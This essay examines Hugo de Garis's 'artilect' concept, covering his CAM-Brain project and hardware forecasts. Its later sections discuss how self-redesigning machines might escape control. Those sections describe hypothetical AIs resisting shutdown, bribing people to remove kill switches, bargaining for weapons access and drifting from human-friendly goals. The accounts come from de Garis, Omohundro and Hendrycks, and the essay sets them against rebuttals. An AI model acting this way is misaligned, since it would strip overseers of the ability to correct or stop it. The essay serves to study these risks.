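# Hugo de Garis's "artilect" and his early essays on Cosmism

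## Who de Garis was and how the word "artilect" came about

Hugo de Garis (born in Sydney in 1947) is a retired AI researcher who spent most of the 1990s in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. During the same years, he warned that work like his could lead to billions of deaths. He both wanted and feared what he called an "artilect" (short for "artificial intellect"), a machine with intelligence orders of magnitude above the human level. In essays and interviews from 1989 to about 2000, he argued that artilects are physically possible, that nobody could keep them obedient, and that people would fight a war over whether to build them.

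De Garis came to AI late. By his own account in *The Artilect War* (2001), the draft of a book he published in 2005, he took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics in Australia, sailed for England in his early twenties and tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics. He then worked in the computer industry in Brussels, but got bored and went back to university at about 40. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from about 2001, adds that he had worked in physics with the quantum theorist David Bohm. De Garis finished his PhD at the Université Libre de Bruxelles in 1991 and moved to Japan on a fellowship early in 1992. From 1993 until February 2000 he headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto.

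### Brain building, step by step

"Brain building" was de Garis's name for joining many small evolved neural networks into one artificial brain. He evolved the networks with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection in software. His doctoral work is the simplest case. It used a network of 16 artificial neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, for a total of 256 connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing through it. At 8 bits per weight, a string of 2,048 zeros and ones describes the whole network.

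The procedure begins with, say, 100 random strings. The program builds the network that each string describes and lets the network's outputs set the angles of a pair of stick legs on a screen. Each string's score is the distance the legs walk in a fixed time. The program discards the low-scoring strings, copies the high-scoring ones, and changes the copies at random, flipping single bits or cutting two strings at the same place and swapping the ends. Most changes make the walking worse, but a few make it better, and after hundreds of rounds the descendants of those few fill the population.

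De Garis repeated this for a simulated four-legged creature named Lizzy, with separate networks, or modules, for walking straight, turning, pecking at food and mating. He evolved other modules to detect signals from the surroundings and to decide which behaviour should run. De Garis thought a large enough collection of such modules could fairly be called an artificial brain. This modest definition doesn't require language, learning after the modules are in place, or anything close to general intelligence.

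With a dozen modules in the simulation, Lizzy slowed visibly on de Garis's Macintosh. In the summer of 1992 an electronic engineer at George Mason University in Virginia told him about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose wiring a user sets by sending in a string of bits. De Garis saw that this string could serve as the string in his genetic algorithm. The algorithm could send in random strings, measure how each circuit performed, and copy and mutate the best, all at electronic speed. He named the idea evolvable hardware, and it grew into a research field with its own conferences.

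De Garis grew the neurons in cellular automata, grids of cells in which each cell changes state at every clock tick by a fixed rule, depending on its own state and its neighbours' states. *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996) describes two phases. First, growth signals travel down a trail of cells and make its end extend, turn or split, until the trails form a tangle of axons and dendrites, the outgoing and incoming fibres of the neurons. Then signals run through the finished network and the program scores the output. The sequence of growth signals is what evolves. De Garis wrote about 11,000 rules by hand for a two-dimensional version and, by his count at the time, more than 140,000 for a three-dimensional one. No chip of the day could hold that many, so in 1996 his assistant Felix Gers designed a much simpler model with one-bit signals. Michael Korkin, an engineer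 in Colorado, then built a computer around it, the CAM-Brain Machine (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine").

De Garis and Korkin (2001) give the clearest account of the final assembly in *An artificial brain*, written around the start of 2000. The machine held 72 reprogrammable chips and could evolve one module in about a second. A human "evolutionary engineer" had to decide what each module should do and how to score it. The machine would evolve the module and copy it into memory, and a "brain architect" would specify which output of one module fed which input of another. Once the memory was full, the machine would run all the modules together, fast enough to steer by radio a life-sized robot kitten with 23 motors.

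De Garis did not expect anyone to understand the evolved circuits. A genetic algorithm works as long as the score keeps rising, however complicated the circuit becomes, a property he called "complexity independence". He conceded that the products tend to be black boxes and that the method "may not be good science", but he thought it might be the only way to build systems with trillions of parts. In his argument about artilects, he likewise treats it as normal for makers not to understand their own machine.

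### What he promised and what arrived

In 1993, when most researchers worked with networks of tens to hundreds of neurons, de Garis announced plans for an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. He recalled that colleagues laughed at him, but the 1996 paper gives the calculation behind his claim. On a workstation, growing and testing one four-neuron network took 6.6 minutes, so evolving a population of 10 over 100 generations took 110 hours. The CAM-8, a special-purpose machine from MIT, would do the same job in about 50 seconds. He scaled this up in proportion and estimated that ten such machines would need nearly five months for a million neurons. He then assumed that the speed and density of electronics would each double every two years, making the machines 256 times as powerful after eight years. A million neurons would then take 13.6 hours and a billion would take 19 months,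 or two months with 100 machines instead of ten.

De Garis noted that these were lower bounds because they left out the time people would spend thinking, an omission that turned out to matter a great deal.

De Garis's concrete plans were smaller than the billion-neuron target. In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a talk he gave in 1997, he still expected the billion neurons on time. But the brain he planned for the kitten, which he would evolve during 1998, had 10,000 modules of roughly 100 neurons each, or a million neurons in total, a thousandth of the target. A plan in his words, posted to a mailing list in December 1997 under the heading *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, had the brain growing tenfold every two years, to 10 million modules and 2,000 engineers by 2005. The figures were lower a year later. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial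 Brains*, a report written in December 1998, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) put the maximum at 40 million neurons in 32,000 modules, but added that the billion was "still reachable if we really want". Around the end of 1999, in an article for Times Higher Education, de Garis gave 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons. He and Korkin expected the kitten to be running around the laboratory in about two years.

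These last totals are the number of neurons the memory could hold. A module in the 1998 design was a cube of 24 cells on a side, or 13,824 cells, with space for one neuron in every block of 12 cells. Each module could therefore hold 1,152 neurons, and 64,000 modules could hold about 74 million. When de Garis announced the 75 million, his group was only about to start work on the machine, beginning with single modules.

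Korkin's firm, Genobyte, delivered the first machine, which had bugs, to ATR in early 1999. The manufacturer had stopped selling the chip during construction, so Korkin had to fight for the remaining stock and test it himself. De Garis and Korkin dated the first research use to December 1999, but de Garis later wrote that true evolution experiments became possible only in mid-2000. By then he had moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels. Goertzel counted four finished machines, at $400,000 each, but reported serious funding problems and conceded that the kitten might never be finished. In February 2001, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis wrote that his team was "starting to design and build" the artificial brain. Starlab went bankrupt that year. De Garis took a post at Utah State University and published his last CAM-Brain paper in 2002. The project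 had produced neither the billion neurons nor the kitten by the end of its deadline year.

Some of this was bad luck with chips and money, but the method also had problems. Single modules learned small tasks, such as producing a steady oscillation, halving an input, and reporting the velocity of a line as it crossed a 16-neuron "retina". But de Garis and Korkin found that a module meant to trace an arbitrary curve followed it fairly well only for a limited time, so longer movements would need several modules working in sequence. Goertzel pointed out that the user also has to specify exactly which outputs the network should give for which inputs, and that plenty of learning, such as learning to deal with other minds, does not take that form.

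De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for a person to devise the function of one module and a way to score it. At a second per module, the machine could in principle evolve all 64,000 in under 18 hours, but devising them would take 32,000 hours of human work. The two men called for a team of 16. By de Garis's account, his manager at ATR preferred one person per project, and one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed 16 years.

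This gives reason to doubt de Garis's timetables, but not his claim that physics allows artilects, since a laboratory can miss its deadline for a machine that is possible to build. He had extrapolated the hardware with some care but treated the human design work as a minor remaining task. In the artilect essays, he forecasts a whole century in the same way.

### The coinage

The word "artilect" appears in the subtitle of *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article de Garis published in *AI Magazine* in the summer of 1989. The abstract defines it as "artificial intellect, ultraintelligent machine". In the article, he predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons within one human generation, and that researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. At the time, he was in Brussels, working with networks of at most 16 neurons.

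In May 1989 he also wrote *The 21st. Century Artilect*, which the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie* published in 1990. In it he already named the two future camps: the "Cosmists", who want artilects built and left free to evolve, and the "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who oppose them so that humans stay dominant on Earth. He had set out the whole scheme about four years before the Kyoto brain project began, so his warning was neither prompted by what he saw in his laboratory there nor supported by his results.

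The general press picked up the word much later. *Artilect*, an entry on the language website World Wide Words, attributes the word to de Garis ("apparently") and illustrates it with newspaper quotations from November and December 1999. The entry defines it far more loosely than he does, as any device that shows autonomous learning behaviour, and also mentions Sony's toy dog Aibo.

The older term, "ultraintelligent machine", goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. The first would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to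 keep it under control. De Garis used "Ultra Intelligent Machine" in the subtitle and keywords of the 1990 essay, though he did not cite Good.

De Garis mainly added to that last condition. Good left it open whether the machine would be docile. De Garis accepted that people would build obedient machines with real intelligence, but wrote that they "are not artilects according to my conception of the word". He worried about the "Darwinian artilect", which experiments on its own structure and keeps the changes that succeed. He also wrote that an artilect is "by definition" beyond human control, so a reader can accept everything he wrote about artilects and still doubt that the very intelligent machines people go on to build will be artilects in his sense. In the 2001 draft, he emphasizes sheer size and uses "artilect" as shorthand for a "godlike massively intelligent machine".

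### The early texts

The main sources for his argument up to 2000, in order of date, are these:

- *What If AI Succeeds?* (summer 1989). De Garis sketches rival political and technological scenarios and calls for a world conference on the "artilect debate".
- *The 21st. Century Artilect* (written in May 1989, published in 1990). This short philosophical essay has his early case on self-modification and on the two camps.
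- "Cosmism: Nano Electronics and 21st Century Global Ideological Warfare" (1995). De Garis cited this essay in the CAM-Brain paper as forthcoming in a book on nanotechnology. He offered to email it to anyone who asked, since he had not yet learned enough HTML to set up a home page.
- The CAM-Brain paper (1996). After many pages on cellular automata, de Garis turns at the very end to brains the size of asteroids and to "species dominance", his name for the question whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species. He calls the middle-term prospects exciting and the long-term ones terrifying.
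- Two *Wired* pieces from 1997, Kristi Coale's "The Architect of Man's Demise" (August) and Roderick Simpson's interview "The Brain Builder" (December).
- The *Times Higher Education* article (around the end of 1999). De Garis explains evolvable hardware to a general academic readership and closes with the claim that storing one bit on each atom would ultimately allow artilects with trillions of trillions of trillions of times the capacity of the human brain.

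## From Moore's law to computers the size of asteroids

De Garis's claim that artilects could have trillions of trillions of trillions of times the capacity of the human brain did not come from his work on neural networks. He got it by asking how many bits a lump of matter could store and how fast those bits could switch. In the 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis reasons roughly as follows:

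1. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. If components keep shrinking until about 2020, a single atom will store one bit, for instance a 1 when the atom is excited and a 0 when it isn't.
2. An object the size of an apple has about 10²⁴ atoms (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Ordinary circuits packed that densely would get so hot that they would explode.
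3. Reversible computing, which means computing without erasing information, generates no heat.
4. Chips are flat because a solid block of circuitry would melt. Without heat, engineers could build blocks the size of a room, a city or an asteroid, though gravity might cause trouble at the size of a moon.
5. An asteroid could store about 10⁴⁰ bits, and a brain has some 10¹⁰ neurons. Even with a trillion bits to simulate each neuron, one asteroid would hold the equivalent of 10¹⁸ brains.

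His earliest essays assumed more modest hardware. In 1989 de Garis relied on chips made of neuron-like components and on optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. He expected these to lead to brain-like computers with millions or perhaps billions of artificial neurons. The asteroid-sized computer with 10⁴⁰ components was in his CAM-Brain paper by 1996 (the encyclopaedia entry *Hugo de Garis* quotes the passage). In his Times Higher Education article, he expected Moore's law to hold for about 20 more years. In 2001 he predicted that computers would reach one bit per atom in 2020, and he repeated that date in a 2008 conference paper.

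### The numbers

In his February 2001 essay, de Garis considered speed as well as storage. He assumed that each atom could switch in a femtosecond, a thousandth of a trillionth of a second. If 10⁴⁰ atoms each switch 10¹⁵ times a second, the asteroid performs 10⁵⁵ operations a second. He put the brain at 10¹⁶, a figure derived in the 2008 paper by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and by about 10 signals a second. The asteroid would therefore perform 10³⁹ times as many operations a second as the brain.

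His figures are not quite consistent. The February essay gives the asteroid 10³⁶ atoms, which would yield only 10⁵¹ operations a second, while the 2008 paper gives 10⁵². He also wrote of asteroids hundreds of kilometres across, but 10⁴⁰ atoms of ordinary rock would make a ball only about 6 km across, and a 200 km asteroid would have nearly 40,000 times as many. By any of these figures, the asteroid would still perform more operations a second than the brain.

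The choice of unit makes a bigger difference. The factor of 10³⁹ is based on equating one bit flip with one signal between neurons, while the estimate of 10¹⁸ brains is based on a trillion bits per neuron. De Garis also thought an artilect would think a million times faster than people, because electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. Multiplying 10¹⁸ brains by that million gives 10²⁴, which is 15 orders of magnitude below his figure of 10³⁹.

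### Why the asteroid must not erase anything

The third step depends on a result of the physicist Rolf Landauer from the 1960s. Earley (2020) explains the reasoning in *Engines of Parsimony*, a study of the physical limits of computing. The laws of physics can run backwards as well as forwards, so information about the past never disappears. When a computer resets a bit to 0, it keeps no record of whether the bit was a 0 or a 1, so that information has to pass into the surroundings, usually as heat. The minimum heat released is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Earley notes that conventional computers use around 10⁸ times as much.

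Ordinary circuits erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, has two inputs and one output, and gives a 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, nobody can tell which of three possible input pairs produced it.

De Garis's figures can be used to calculate how much heat his asteroid would give off if it worked like this, though he did not do so himself. Erasing 10⁵⁵ bits a second at room temperature would release about 3 × 10³⁴ watts, or about 75 million times the output of the Sun. Cooling the machine to the 3 kelvin of deep space would reduce this only a hundredfold. Even the apple-sized version would give off about 16 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so de Garis was right that it would explode.

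Reversible gates avoid the erasure by having as many outputs as inputs. De Garis's example is the Fredkin gate, which has three of each. The first input passes through unchanged, and the other two swap places only if the first is a 1. Anyone who knows the outputs can therefore work out the inputs. To compute "A and B", one feeds in A, B and a 0, and the answer appears on the third output.

The other two outputs are leftovers. Landauer thought they would pile up until they filled the memory, and clearing them would generate heat again. About a decade later, Charles Bennett found a solution. The computer runs forwards to the answer, copies it, and runs the calculation backwards, which turns the leftovers back into the original inputs without erasing anything. De Garis noted that this takes about twice as long.

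### Why "no heat" is an ideal

De Garis took Bennett's result to mean that computers can run without generating heat, with "in principle, no limit to size". But Earley calls computing with no energy losses "all but impossible". Designers can bring the losses as close to zero as they like, though usually only by making the computer run more slowly.

The trouble comes from errors. Physicists once imagined a computer made of perfectly elastic billiard balls on a frictionless table, which would run forever after one push. Bennett calculated that even the changing gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomize the balls within a few hundred collisions. Engineers can correct such errors, but doing so means discarding information about them, which produces heat again.

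De Garis wanted his atoms to switch in a femtosecond without losing energy. Earley gives a quantum limit on speed, which is that a system can change state each second at most as many times as its energy divided by Planck's constant. For 10¹⁵ changes a second, each atom needs about 4 electronvolts, roughly the energy of a chemical bond. Ordinary matter can provide this much energy per atom, but not much more.

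The machine would have to lose almost none of that energy. A ball 6 km across with its surface at 300 kelvin (27°C) radiates about 52 billion watts. At 10⁵⁵ operations a second, each operation could waste only about two trillion-trillionths of Landauer's minimum. No known law forbids this outright, but Earley's trade-off between speed and loss makes it very hard to believe at femtosecond speeds.

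A slower machine would still be impressive. The table gives the number of operations the same ball could sustain if it had enough power and heat were the only limit.

| Assumption | Bit operations per second | Multiple of de Garis's figure for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| No heat, every atom switching each femtosecond (de Garis) | 10⁵⁵ | 10³⁹ |
| One erasure per operation, at Landauer's minimum | 2 × 10³¹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
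| One erasure per operation, at 10⁸ times the minimum, as in conventional computers | 2 × 10²³ | 2 × 10⁷ |

The figure of 10⁵⁵ depends entirely on reversible computing. Even without it, a machine could do far more raw processing than a brain, since the capacity in the bottom row still equals that of 20 million brains.

Earley also calculates how much computers must slow down as they grow. Irreversible computers can only get rid of heat through their surface, so their total speed grows with surface area, and the inside of a large one has to sit mostly idle. The total speed of reversible computers grows faster than their surface area but still more slowly than their volume. If a ball-shaped computer grew from 2 cm to 6 km across, each part would have to run about 550 times slower on average if the computer were reversible, and about 300,000 times slower if it were irreversible.

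Distance imposes another limit. Light takes 20 microseconds to cross 6 km, which is 20 billion switching times. De Garis wrote that an artilect spreading its thinking over a whole asteroid could do the work of a four-year PhD in picoseconds or less. But light travels only 0.3 mm in a picosecond, so no task that involves the whole asteroid could finish that quickly.

Still, 20 microseconds is short compared with the roughly one millisecond a nerve signal takes to cross a human head, so the asteroid could act as one mind at a faster pace than ours. But each small region would do a vast amount of work between messages, so the asteroid might be more like a large population than a single thinker.

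### Where the hardware stands

The forecast for 2020 failed, although IBM physicists did store a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017. They needed a scanning tunnelling microscope and temperatures near absolute zero to do it.

Commercial chips are nowhere near that scale. In June 2026, IBM announced a chip technology that fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail (IBM, 2026). IBM calls it a 0.7-nanometre technology, but such names no longer correspond to any physical dimension, as The Next Web noted in *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026). Assuming a fingernail of 1 square centimetre, each transistor has a patch about 30 nanometres wide, with several thousand atoms in the top layer of silicon alone.

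The new technology is nearly twice as dense as the one IBM announced in 2021, so this doubling took five years, while de Garis had expected one or two. At that pace, it would take about 60 more years to reach one transistor per surface atom. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that IBM expects the design to reach the market in five years at the earliest.

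Speed has fallen further behind. De Garis expected circuits to keep getting faster as they shrank because signals would have less distance to travel. Earley observed in 2020 that the clock speeds of consumer processors had stopped rising at 3 to 4 billion cycles a second, around 300,000 times slower than de Garis's femtosecond switching.

De Garis was closer to right about three-dimensional circuits. According to IBM Research's *What is a nanostack*, the extra density comes from stacking transistors on top of one another. These stacks are far from a solid block, which would also need a way to cope with faulty parts. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a forecast from the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that much bigger chips would be practical if circuits could tolerate errors, and that evolvable hardware, de Garis's own research area, might provide this tolerance.

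Reversible computing has moved from theory to early hardware. Earley and the company Vaire Computing are working on chips that recycle energy that would otherwise become waste heat. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, October 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using about five times the minimum energy physics allows. The bit operates at −269°C, where that minimum is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy pumping the heat back out to cancel that advantage, and real ones use more. De Garis thought the industry would inevitably adopt reversible computing, but it has so far managed without it.

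### Is capacity the same as intelligence?

De Garis's colleagues accused him of assuming that enough memory and speed alone would produce intelligence. In the 2001 draft he replied that they might be right, but that this would not change his basic thesis much, since science would in time learn how nature builds intelligent creatures. In the February 2001 essay he conceded that size and speed are only "prerequisites". In 2008 he went further, writing that the top supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain but "far from being intelligent by human standards".

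Animal brains also suggest that intelligence doesn't depend on neuron count alone. *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology* (2019) lists 86 billion neurons for humans and 207 billion for African elephants. Bees have only about a million, yet they can fly, navigate, communicate and build hives.

Performing trillions of times more operations also doesn't necessarily make a machine "trillions of times smarter." If a computer can solve a puzzle only by trying every combination of a series of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work. A machine with 10³⁹ times the brain's speed could handle only about 130 more choices in the same time. On other problems the extra speed would help much more, so the ratio of operations doesn't convert into any fixed ratio of intelligence.

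De Garis hoped that quantum computing would help, because N quantum bits can represent 2ᴺ combinations at once. But measuring them yields just one combination. For a plain search through all 2ᴺ combinations, the best possible quantum method still needs about 2 to the power N/2 steps.

De Garis expected the design of an artilect to come mainly from the brain. He argued that nature builds intelligent creatures out of molecules, so science can do the same. He expected molecule-sized robots to map the brain's circuits, after which researchers would develop an "intelligence theory" that explained why Einstein was smarter than other people. Engineers could then plot intelligence against the relevant features of the brain and extend the line. Where the circuits were too complicated for anyone to design, they would use artificial evolution, as de Garis did in his own brain-building project.

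The argument from nature is strong, but it only covers intelligence up to the human level. The difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is a very small range from which to extrapolate across dozens of orders of magnitude. Beyond that range, the trend might continue or level off, or the quality it tracks might stop mattering.

### How capable AI actually arrived

Developers built today's leading AI models without waiting for a map of the brain or for atomic memory. They train large artificial neural networks on text and then improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The idea of simple connected units comes from the brain, as it did in the "connectionism" that excited de Garis in 1989, but little of the networks' detailed design comes from neuroscience.

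They also needed far less computing than an asteroid-sized computer could provide. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

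By de Garis's estimate, a single brain sends 10²⁶ signals between neurons in about 300 years. If one arithmetic operation counts as one signal, his apple-sized machine, at 10⁴⁰ operations a second, would match that total in a hundredth of a trillionth of a second.

Algorithms contribute more than de Garis allowed for. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. That equals more than two and a half doublings a year, compared with one in the fastest version of Moore's law that de Garis used.

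Hardware still matters. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. De Garis's extrapolation left out that a company can expand its computing much faster than Moore's law by buying more chips.

Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to the product of research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. In that model, doubling only the compute speeds up progress by about 37%.

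Many algorithms also help only at a large scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some help little or even do harm in small training runs and become more useful as the runs grow. This supports de Garis's view that computing power is a prerequisite, because the 16-neuron networks he had in 1989 were too small to show that such methods work.

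## Why machines that redesign themselves would escape control

Even if physics allows artilects, their makers might still keep them obedient. In the 1990 essay, de Garis argued that they could not, because a machine that redesigns itself may also redesign whatever made it obey. An atomic bomb is dangerous, he wrote, but it has no intelligence, so people stay in charge of it. His argument runs as follows:

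1. Electronic signals are so much faster than nerve signals that an artilect could evolve very quickly by human standards.
2. Genes fix the architecture of a human brain. An artilect could run "Darwinian experiments" on itself, build the successful results into its structure, and keep adding components.
3. It might discover new principles of intelligence and use them in its next redesign. The smarter it became, the better and faster it would redesign itself, until it reached a "take-off point" beyond which people would seem to it as mice seem to us.
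4. People could not foresee what a change would do, because that would take a greater intellect than theirs. They could only watch.
5. Some change might alter the artilect's "moral circuits", so that it no longer felt any sympathy for people. If materials ran short, it might then decide to remove them.

De Garis based the last step of his argument on how people treat animals. People kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms. He saw human morality as merely a product of human evolution, so a machine with a different history might not share it.

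The fourth step is weaker than it looks. In his laboratory, de Garis scored the performance of circuits he did not understand, and people could test a modified artilect in the same way. But a test covers only what the testers thought to measure, and its result is out of date if the machine changes again before they finish.

### How fast is the take-off?

The third step is the loop that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which intelligent machines design even more intelligent ones. Whether this leads to a rapid rise in intelligence depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

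Suppose intelligence can be measured on a scale, and each redesign makes the machine 10% more intelligent and 10% faster at the next redesign. If the first takes a year, 25 redesigns take about ten years and make the machine 11 times as intelligent. Mathematically, infinitely many redesigns would fit into 11 years, though physical limits would end the process earlier. But if each redesign also takes 10% more work than the last, every one takes a full year, and intelligence doubles only about every seven years. With 20% more work each time, each redesign takes longer than the last. De Garis assumed that the redesigns would speed up, but did not show that the work required would grow slowly enough for this to happen.

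A reader had pointed out to de Garis that a very fast take-off would leave people no time to argue about artilects. In the 2001 draft, he replied that the "climbing time" between the first signs of real intelligence and explosive growth would last decades. He expected brain builders to need at least 50 years before they began to make real achievements. Yet in the same chapter he wrote that an artilect of human intelligence "becomes a genius an hour later". Both claims can be true only if nearly all of the climbing time comes before the machine reaches human intelligence.

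### The puzzle of top-level structures

A machine that changes itself needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. A chess program, for example, has a rule for scoring positions. A second procedure could try different scoring rules and keep the ones that win more games, and a third could evaluate whether winning is the right aim. But a physical machine has a limited number of such levels, so nothing inside it evaluates the top one. De Garis called these top-level structures "givens" and asked how an artilect that changed them could judge whether the change was an improvement.

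De Garis tentatively proposed survival as the test of whether a redesign is better. In biology, a new structure counts as better if it helps the organism survive, and he thought it "just possible" that artilects would have to use the same standard.

Survival only works as a standard if something can die, however, and an artilect would be more or less immortal. A failed experiment might also be a new artilect that refused to let its "parents" terminate it. If they let every such offspring live, each experiment would add another immortal being that used up scarce resources. De Garis saw three ways out:

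- Artilects could limit the number of experiments, but then their evolution would stagnate.
- Newer versions could replace older ones, which amounts to reproduction and death.
- The growing population could migrate into space in search of more resources.

Survival might decide which new standards last, but the machine could also use its old standard to judge a new one before adopting it, or people outside the machine could judge it. Much of the later debate is about which of these would happen.

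### Asimov's laws and the kill switch

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, three built-in laws forbid robots to harm people, make them obey human orders, and let them protect themselves only when this doesn't conflict with the other two. One reader suggested to de Garis that engineers put "respect for humanity" into the basic start-up program of early artilects, and that these artilects would pass it on to later generations.

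De Garis had thought Asimov's laws naive since he was a teenager. Engineers could write such laws into a machine they had designed, but he expected to evolve artificial brains that their makers would not fully understand. Even if the makers found a way to build in a prohibition, random mutations in the instructions for growing the circuits would change it. A smart enough artilect could also undo it.

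The strongest of these reasons is that it is hard to write a rule into a system that nobody fully understands, a problem that doesn't depend on mutation. The argument from mutation is weaker because the programmer of a genetic algorithm chooses which bits may mutate and could lock the ones that encode the prohibition, although a locked circuit might still behave differently once the circuits around it changed. An artilect that could undo its programming would also still need a reason to do so.

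De Garis also rejected kill switches. They might work on an isolated machine, but to stop an artilect spread across a network, people would have to destroy the network, which he compared to losing the internet and all the world's computers. If the artilect had a survival instinct, it might also bribe someone to remove the switch, by offering a cure for cancer, for example. Other readers proposed denying artilects access to weapons. He answered that a clever machine could bargain for access, and that a machine cut off from the world would not be worth building.

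### What the definition settles

De Garis did not count obedient machines as artilects, so artilects escape control partly by definition. The rest of his argument is a prediction that somebody will build self-modifying machines.

He gave two main reasons for this. One was military rivalry, since each power would fear that the other was building smarter "soldier robots". The other was that machines could reach ultra-intelligence only by evolving. This second reason is less convincing now. Developers train neural networks mainly by calculating how to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and have got much further this way than de Garis did with random mutation. But they still don't fully understand the systems they produce, which is the problem he associated with evolution.

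### Would a machine change its own goals?

The take-off is also hard to reconcile with the drift in moral circuits. A take-off requires the machine to get better at redesigning itself, but its changes become less random as it gets better at predicting their effects.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification. Omohundro (2009) gives the reason in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper. If a machine makes its algorithms more efficient, it will do better at its goal from then on. But if it accidentally changes the goal, its future actions will serve its current goal less well. It therefore has a reason to improve itself, but also to study itself carefully first.

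Omohundro allowed for three exceptions in which a machine might change its own goals. It might have a goal that refers to its own stored goals, it might delete rarely used parts of a goal to save memory, or it might make itself want revenge so that others believe its threats.

This would make the reader's suggestion about the start-up program much more promising, since a machine that started out respecting people would try to keep doing so. But a machine would protect a badly chosen goal just as firmly. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because then it couldn't play, and it would take resources from others so that it could play more. So even if de Garis is wrong about drift, he could still be right about the danger, which would then come from the goals the makers put in at the start.

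De Garis could reply in three ways. Omohundro's machine judges the future by its present goals, but a machine that judged each future by the goals it would have then might prefer to switch to easier ones. The machine also has to know what its goals are, and Omohundro conceded that in early systems they may be hidden in a complicated algorithm. Finally, if nobody can foresee the behaviour of a greater intellect, as the fourth step of the 1990 argument holds, an artilect can't be sure that a smarter successor will share its goals. It might then refuse to build one, which would stop the take-off, or take the risk, which would bring back the drift in goals.

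De Garis later suggested that mutations could also arise by accident. According to 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012), he feared that cosmic rays would alter the molecular-scale circuits of even a "human friendly" AI. Engineers typically guard against such errors by storing several copies of each bit and using the majority value. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the chance that at least two flip is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce it further.

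### Selection among many machines

Even if every machine protected its own goals, the mix of goals among machines could change through natural selection. The best-known version of this argument is Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, each generation somewhat resembles the last, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three conditions because companies and armies will use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do best.

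Hendrycks expected this to favour systems with weak constraints. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. Suppose half of all AIs are of each type and the second type spreads 10% faster per generation. After 50 generations, less than 1% of AIs would be the law-abiding type. He also thought that millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

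This is close to de Garis's suggestion that survival would become the standard, but here the standard comes from competition, so no artilect has to adopt it or mutate its own moral circuits.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that it matters who does the selecting. Dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by controlling which dogs reproduce. AI systems are "domesticated" in the same sense as long as people decide which ones to copy and release. They also saw no reason why a machine that planned its own changes should select blindly. They added that domesticated AIs could still be unsafe, since people also breed fighting dogs, and agreed with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision could be a grave danger.

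De Garis's Darwinian artilect is feral from the start, so Boudry and Friederich's reply does not settle what such a machine would do. The reply does identify control over copying as something definite that people can hold on to. Hendrycks worries that competition will push people to give up that control.

### Bryson and Kime's objection

In *Just Another Artifact* (1998), the AI researchers Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime cited de Garis's 1990 essay as a summary of fears they considered unfounded. They argued that people design and control programs for particular purposes, and that programs can magnify human mistakes just as levers and pulleys can. In their view, people see language and reason as the essence of being human, so they identify too closely with machines that show some of either and assume that these machines must also want power. A chess program can beat most people without any notion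 of power. Bryson and Kime thought such fears distract from the real danger of careless or malicious use by the people in charge.

A later version, *Just an Artifact*, repeats the objection and again cites de Garis. Both versions recommend the precautions already usual for other important technology, such as regular audits. Credit card companies, for example, let software flag suspicious purchases but have a person phone the customer.

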